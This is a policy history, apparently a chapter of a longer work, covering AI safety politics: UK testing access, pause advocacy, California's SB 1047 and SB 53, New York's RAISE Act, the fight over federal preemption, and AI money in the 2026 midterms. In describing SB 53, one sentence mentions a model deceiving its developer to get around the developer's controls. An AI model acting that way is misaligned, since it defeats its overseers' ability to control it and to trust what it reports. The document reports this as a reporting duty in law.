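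Access still depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as the companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that nobody relying on another country's technology could count on permanent access.

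The government has responded by giving the institute a larger role. The autumn Budget included another £120 million for it, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). At the end of November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to brief the prime minister on the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. Burnham then called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI that could build its own successors. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

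### Quiet influence or open campaigning

Britain was the strongest example yet of what working quietly with officials could achieve. Many people in AI safety had long preferred this approach, partly because they feared that publicity would make powerful AI more attractive. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* concedes that this fear had some basis, since *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

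The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It organises protests and wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Holly Elmore, who had been active in the effective altruism movement since university, founded its American branch. She has complained that the movement's big funders avoided pause advocacy because they were too close to the AI companies.

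The pattern of funding fits her complaint. The organisation that asked for a pause in March 2023 had its own cryptocurrency fortune, while the one that relied on Open Philanthropy asked for nothing that would cost a company money. But Open Philanthropy had a simpler reason for caution, because it was paying for fellows and think tanks in Washington, whose access depended on looking neutral. Also funding protests could have put that access at risk.

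Effective altruists also disagreed about whether a pause would work. Some worried that careful companies might stop while careless ones, or China, caught up. FLI replied in 2023 that six months wasn't long enough for anyone to catch up. That argument doesn't support a much longer halt, so many campaigners who want one ask companies to stop only if all the others do. Such a promise is easy to make, but it would need an agreement that outsiders could check.

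MIRI had spent most of its history on technical research and treated mass persuasion as a distraction. In March 2023 Yudkowsky refused to sign FLI's letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. Early in 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time.

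In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Written for general readers, the book restates Yudkowsky's old warning about AI with the wrong goals and argues that today's training methods produce systems with aims nobody chose. They propose a worldwide ban, which no single company or country could deliver, so it makes sense that they took the argument to the public. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders, and in March Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

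The following month someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate campaigning produced few attacks on oil executives. One attack is too little evidence to show whether campaigning makes violence more or less likely.

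The commentator Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would drop extinction and end up fighting over jobs, children's safety and data centres, because those issues draw crowds. He says it could also waste the experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First thinks Congress will legislate on AI whatever happens, and that people without organised voters behind them will be left out. Both can cite a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

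## California's SB 1047 and the fight over state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophe. It was the first major AI bill that a group close to effective altruism helped to write and openly sponsored. The group, the Center for AI Safety, had organised the extinction statement the year before. It set up a lobbying arm partly because Wiener and other politicians were asking for help.

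Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears of another Donald Trump presidency* reports that SB 1047's backers worried Trump would undo federal AI safety rules if he won. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but by then California's governor had vetoed the bill.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. Anyone who trained a covered model further became responsible for the result if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. The original developer remained responsible after smaller changes.

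The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

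A developer had duties at each stage:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan that said how it would test for danger. It had to follow the plan and publish a version without trade secrets.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or help cause critical harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, it couldn't release the model.
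3. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Companies renting out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

SB 1047 let developers judge the risk of their models themselves, whereas the federal licensing proposals of 2023 would have required them to get permission. The attorney general could sue developers who hadn't taken "reasonable care". A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' plans. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training ($10 million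 for a $100 million model), and 30 per cent for later violations.

The shutdown rule caused the most confusion. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that this "kill switch" would in effect destroy open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. But in the final text, the rule covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company didn't have to switch off copies others had downloaded.

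Liability was a more serious problem for open models. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer can't recall it, so a cautious company might have stopped publishing its best models. Start-ups far below the $100 million threshold could then have lost the free models they built on.

### Anthropic's amendments

The bill was stricter at first. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a "positive safety determination", which required a developer to reasonably believe that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the rules.

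That summer Anthropic offered its support if Wiener changed the bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists some of its requests:

- no penalties unless a violation did harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety;
- no Frontier Model Division;
- no mention of perjury or criminal penalties;
- no checks on cloud customers.

The bill changed substantially in an Assembly committee on 15 August. The final version met the first request for fines on developers, replaced the division with a nine-member board and relied on civil remedies, but it kept the cloud checks. Six days later Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain of this. Many people took the letter as a lukewarm endorsement.

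The AI company closest to effective altruism had weakened the bill. After the amendments, the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply, but the state couldn't fine a developer for a poor safety plan until harm had occurred or was imminent. A fine does little good after the kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's two other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster for academics and others. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says a deal put the cluster and the safety rules into one bill.

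Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported SB 1047. So did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who, according to The Nation (2024), predicted that the bill wouldn't stifle AI as critics feared. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, and Encode Justice recruited more than 100 of the union's members. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor who supported the bill, was a long-time effective altruist married to Tasha McCauley, who had voted to fire Sam Altman. Others in the union dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe but disliked what AI was doing to their work.

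OpenAI said AI was a matter for the federal government, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, according to ThePrint. Google also objected, as did the researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and three California Democrats in Congress: Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats still argued that the bill endangered the open models that help small firms compete.

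The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator ran the loudest campaign against the bill. Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Wiener called this "categorically false". The bill did mention perjury at the time, but perjury means lying in a sworn statement, not failing to anticipate misuse.

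The public seems to have supported SB 1047. After opponents released a poll with a loaded question, the two sides agreed on fairer wording. In a poll that used it, Californians supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

### "EA just doing EA things"

Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". The policy writer Dean Ball made this charge most fully in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, writing that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, a cause Wiener had long supported.

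Ball thought that people who had worried about AI together for decades had formed an echo chamber, and that Wiener listened to them because they turned up first. He also accused them of self-interest. While working on the bill, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded a company that might have sold services to help developers comply with it. Hendrycks gave up his shares, which Alexander valued at around $20 million.

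Nathan Calvin of the center's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without believing in a murderous AI, since hackers or foreign states could use AI to attack infrastructure or design biological weapons. Alexander added that three of the biggest AI companies opposed SB 1047, which made it harder to argue that the bill was their plot to shut out competitors.

Ball was right about the money and the drafting, but neither was hidden. The center was a named sponsor, which is more open than paying for a fellow in a Senate office. The housing grants are weak evidence, because plenty of people want California to build more homes. Ball also wrote that almost everyone outside effective altruism opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the poll and with support from the actors' union and Musk. The worry about an echo chamber is fairer, because the group that advised Wiener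 had firm views on open models, the issue on which the bill was weakest.

### The veto

The state Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. After the summer's lobbying, the bill passed by narrower margins, 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate by Alexander's count (some tallies differ by a vote). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, and said a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

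Alexander doubted that anyone sincerely opposed the bill for exempting small models, since its critics had spent months demanding that exemption. He suspected that Newsom was repaying Ron Conway, a technology investor who had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047.

The veto message still had a point, because the bill could have missed a dangerous model as training became cheaper. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have lowered the bill's computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have stayed and risen with inflation.

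Newsom's later approval of SB 53 makes it hard to believe that he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it missed small models. He appointed a group of experts, including Li, and their report recommended more transparency. Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and applies most of its duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. SB 53 therefore covers small models no better than SB 1047 would have, and it places much lighter requirements on large ones.

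### What California and New York passed instead

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who, like Wiener, later ran for Congress, sponsored it. As passed, the bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly audits and set fines of up to $30 million.

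Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to rewrite the whole bill. Legislative leaders kept some of what she wanted to remove, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the result with SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

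| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Models over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | As in California |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
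| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Safety staff protected | No special protection |
| Largest fine | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computing | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

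The biggest loss is the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under either law, a company that finds its model dangerous may still release it, as long as the company publishes its assessment and follows its own plan. The company may also weaken that plan. California requires only that it publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company covered by the main duties. SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train.

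The provisions that survived mostly require disclosure. Safety plans used to be voluntary promises, but California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own plan. Whistleblower protections also survived there. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) had noted that the big companies said little about those protections in their letters opposing SB 1047.

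SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any covered developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe more likely. Under the RAISE Act, New York's regulator can write further reporting rules, so the law may become stricter without another vote.

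After the veto, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. California has since passed two of those three. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked instead whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one much larger AI bill. An even broader alliance formed in the next fight, but its aim was to stop Congress from cancelling state laws.

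### The moratorium vote

In May 2025 Republicans in Congress put a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. This was a form of *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law, but it included no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies.

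Effective altruists were a small part of the opposition to the moratorium. Inside Privacy lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reports that the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the whole bill, and that the progressive group Public Citizen also campaigned against the moratorium.

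Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws on child safety and privacy. She and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for such laws, but the deal collapsed within days. She then co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, which passed 99 to 1 on 1 July (Gross 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some senators who had wanted a moratorium must have voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

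### Trump's order and the position in late 2026

Trump tried again without Congress on 11 December 2025, when he signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous". It also called for a draft law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

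An executive order can't repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC has argued, but lawsuits can still put pressure on a state. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law over the industry's objections.

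The industry argues that companies can't follow 50 different rulebooks. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The problem is real for small businesses that use AI in many states, but much less serious for the few companies building the largest models, because New York copied most of its law from California. California accepts the case for a single rulebook within its borders, since SB 53 stops cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic AI risk.

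In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting. The ban on new audit requirements would prevent states from reviving the audits in SB 1047.

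Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December. Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

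Effective altruists can't count on all the other opponents of preemption to defend laws like SB 53. In November the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states keep protecting consumers, workers and children, but it wanted the federal government to handle risks of national and international scope (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar distinction (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), though he also plans to reintroduce a state bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. A compromise that kept state rules on deepfakes and children's safety but left catastrophic risk to Congress would satisfy many of the people who defeated the moratorium. It would also end the kind of state law that Wiener and the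 Center for AI Safety set out to pass in 2024.

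## AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

While Congress debated whether to override state AI laws, people on both sides raised money to influence the midterm elections. By 6 November 2026, three days after the vote, super PACs focused on AI had spent about $72.3 million on congressional races. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). People linked to effective altruism were among the donors, but a good part of the $44.4 million came from others.

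### The two networks and their allies

The political committee Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook in place of state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Its federal filings show $76 million in income by mid-October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Press reports often give a total of $125 million, which probably includes pledges and gifts to its sister committees.

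Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future, which Carson called "the forcing function" in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Its central body, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that may do some political work without naming its donors. It passes money to super PACs, which must disclose their donors.

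| Group | Who runs or funds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, other AI safety donors, many unnamed | Backs Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | Backed Alex Bores in New York |
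| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | Backed Bores, and Manny Rutinel in Colorado |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | Attacks candidates the industry supports |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists and donors | Attacks Republicans over AI |

The groups linked to effective altruism are in the second and third rows. Public First's named donors include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and others from the movement and the Bay Area's AI safety community. Another Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler, created Dream NYC. Gage calls the last two groups in the table "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a political liability. They came from labour and Democratic politics but ended up on the same side as people who fear extinction.

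The $72.3 million covers only *independent expenditures*, meaning adverts and other messages for or against a named candidate that a group pays for without consulting the campaign. It leaves out salaries, transfers between committees and adverts about issues. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, which counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' own totals add up to more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. None of these totals is final, because post-election filings were not due until 3 December.

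### What Anthropic and its staff gave

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February and gave another $20 million in July. At the time of the second gift, Anthropic (2026) stressed that both were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Many people had taken the first gift for campaign money, and Bloomberg Government (2026) titled its article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*.

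Even with the restriction, Anthropic's money can indirectly increase election spending. If it pays for the polling and public education, the group can spend other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) also can't make elections its main activity, so $40 million for other purposes lets it spend more on politics.

Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised over $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, about a quarter of the total, and other donors had given the rest. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Anthropic's share at half, apparently because it compares the company's total as of July with the total from all donors as of June.

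Amodei's personal gift had no such restriction. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that he gave $1 million in May to the Public First super PAC, which could spend the money for or against candidates.

Employees also gave directly to campaigns. By the end of March, Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI's had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average Anthropic donor had given over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. An individual may give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, so the largest donors, one of whom had given over $146,000, spread their money over many campaigns.

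Anthropic employees gave at least $186,000 to Alex Bores's campaign and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener's. Staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours also gave to both. These sums are small next to a super PAC's, but a campaign can do more with the money because it can hire staff, hold rallies and choose its own message, while a super PAC has to guess what would help.

### Alex Bores in New York

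Bores, a state assembly member who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is so safely Democratic that the primary would decide its representative. Leading the Future began opposing him in November 2025, and he was the only candidate it opposed in the first half of 2026.

Its adverts attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores said he had left because of that work, and pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had donated to Leading the Future.

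By 19 February Think Big had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm was putting in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By polling day on 23 June, AI super PACs had spent over $27 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* breaks it down:

| Group | Position on Bores | Amount |
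|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against | over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For | over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | For | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $2.5 million |

Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 39 per cent to 35. The AI industry's opponents spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as the industry spent attacking him, so the result doesn't show that the industry bought the seat. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for both the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent on attacking Bores.

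Bores gained ground during the attacks. When they began, the betting market Kalshi gave him a 10 per cent chance of winning and Lasher 61 per cent. On the eve of the vote, the figures were 31 and 68 per cent. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind, and the polls in May put the gap at four points or less. The attacks brought him national press coverage and sympathetic donors, who paid for adverts at the same time, so nobody can say whether the coverage or the adverts helped him.

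Leading the Future may have lost more from the race than it gained. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to the same backlash. Lasher, the winner, told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

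### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up after almost 40 years. In California, the top two candidates in the primary advance to the general election regardless of party. In June, voters chose two Democrats, Wiener and Connie Chan, a city supervisor with strong union support. Pelosi had endorsed Chan in May.

Public First supported Wiener early on through a political committee whose funders included Garry Tan of Y Combinator, who opposed SB 1047. In October, Public First added $3 million through a pro-Wiener super PAC. That sum alone could have exceeded all the money in Chan's campaign account, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026).

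Chan conceded on 4 November, when Wiener led 55 per cent to 44 with just over half the votes counted, though she expected the gap to narrow (KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Campaign filings show at least $18 million of spending on Wiener's side and $5 million on Chan's. *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) also lists his experience and head start as advantages. October's $3 million was about a sixth of the money on Wiener's side, which would have outspent Chan's by three to one without it.

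*Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) describes how the two candidates disagreed about how to regulate it. A win for Chan therefore wouldn't have been a win for the AI industry. The same was largely true of the race between Bores and Lasher. In both cities, AI safety donors were paying for expertise and commitment, since Wiener and Bores had written AI laws and would probably write more. That may be very valuable, but the donations added few votes in Congress for regulation beyond those it would have had anyway.

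### The other races

Apart from San Francisco, these were the main general-election contests in which AI groups had taken sides.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham (R), $3.2–4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance against | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance against | Buckhout lost |
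| Florida 25th | Public First for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D), in the primary | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| Ohio 7th | Public First for Brian Poindexter (D) | Poindexter won |
| Pennsylvania 7th | Public First for Bob Brooks (D) | Brooks won |
| Texas 9th, Texas 35th, Alabama 2nd | Public First for three Republicans | All three lost |
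| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Ohio, Senate | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together against Jon Husted (R) | Husted lost |
| Arizona 1st | Guardrails Alliance against Jay Feely (R) | Feely lost |
| California 34th | Guardrails Alliance against Jimmy Gomez (D) | Gomez lost |
| Maine, Michigan and Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-industry group, for three Republicans, about $2 million | All three lost |

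Tomorrow Together's five other targets, all Republicans, lost too.

The industry had the better overall record. When Bloomberg counted, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

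### Why the effect of the money is hard to see

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A candidate's party correctly predicts every result in the table except those of Ricketts and Gomez, regardless of who paid for the adverts. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, as similar candidates would have done without AI money. The populist groups' perfect record is just as hard to interpret, because nearly all their targets were Republicans in a very bad year for the party.

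A better test would compare each candidate with others of the same party in similar districts. Suppose Democrats in such districts did eight points better than in 2024, and those Public First backed did nine points better. The money could then have added about one point, but Public First might instead have picked stronger candidates. Only a randomised trial would rule that out, for instance by drawing lots to decide which towns in a district see the adverts first. Effective altruists became known for asking charities for this kind of evidence, but none of the groups seems to have published any.

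A partisan wave can't explain the results of contests within one party, but there were few of these contests and their results were mixed. Bores lost with $19 million of AI safety money supporting him, while Wiener won and had far more total money than his opponent. In North Carolina, Valerie Foushee narrowly survived a Democratic primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First super PAC, which may well have mattered in such a close race.

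The adverts also make it hard to treat any of these results as a vote on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas its Republican sister committee promoted a "MAGA warrior". In Colorado, the adverts that Public First's money helped pay for were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights.

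Voters cared about AI, though mostly because of more immediate concerns than extinction. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballots on data centres. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The industry's support may have hurt Graham more than it helped, although the Democratic wave also reached other Republican strongholds.

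### Secret donors in a movement that asks for transparency

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue in AI policy. In spring 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it wouldn't name. Anthropic's gift couldn't be used for these transfers, so the money must have come from other donors. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism can't easily be dismissed as hostile.

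Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. Safety reports are meant to reveal dangerous models, while donor lists are meant to reveal who is influencing politicians. But the argument for both kinds of transparency is that outsiders can't judge what they can't see, and a group that makes this argument to AI companies should expect others to apply it to the group's own funding.

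A second case came in June, in the Colorado primary that made Rutinel the Democratic candidate. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which spent $1 million on adverts for him and $1 million on adverts against his rival, Shannon Bird. Voters only learned where the money came from afterwards, when Public First confirmed it to Transformer for the article *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. Public First's spokesperson said that the group hadn't paid for any particular adverts and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen which to run.

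In 2022, Bankman-Fried's super PAC had similarly funded support for Flynn through a committee for Asian American politics. Latino Victory is more plausibly independent than that committee, because it had existed since 2014 and had endorsed Rutinel eight months before the primary. The transfer was legal, but voters might have wanted to know that the money came from AI safety donors, since Rutinel had ties to effective altruism and had sponsored Colorado's AI law.

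Critics of Public First could at first argue that Leading the Future behaved better because it named the donors to its main super PAC. That argument is weaker now. The Intercept reported in October that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept. It also funds its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI.

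### A company and its own regulation

*AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes a broader complaint about both sides. It counts more than $180 million from a handful of AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and secretive non-profits, and argues that this money drowns out everyone else with a stake in AI policy. By that reasoning, Anthropic's donations are objectionable even if they support good policies.

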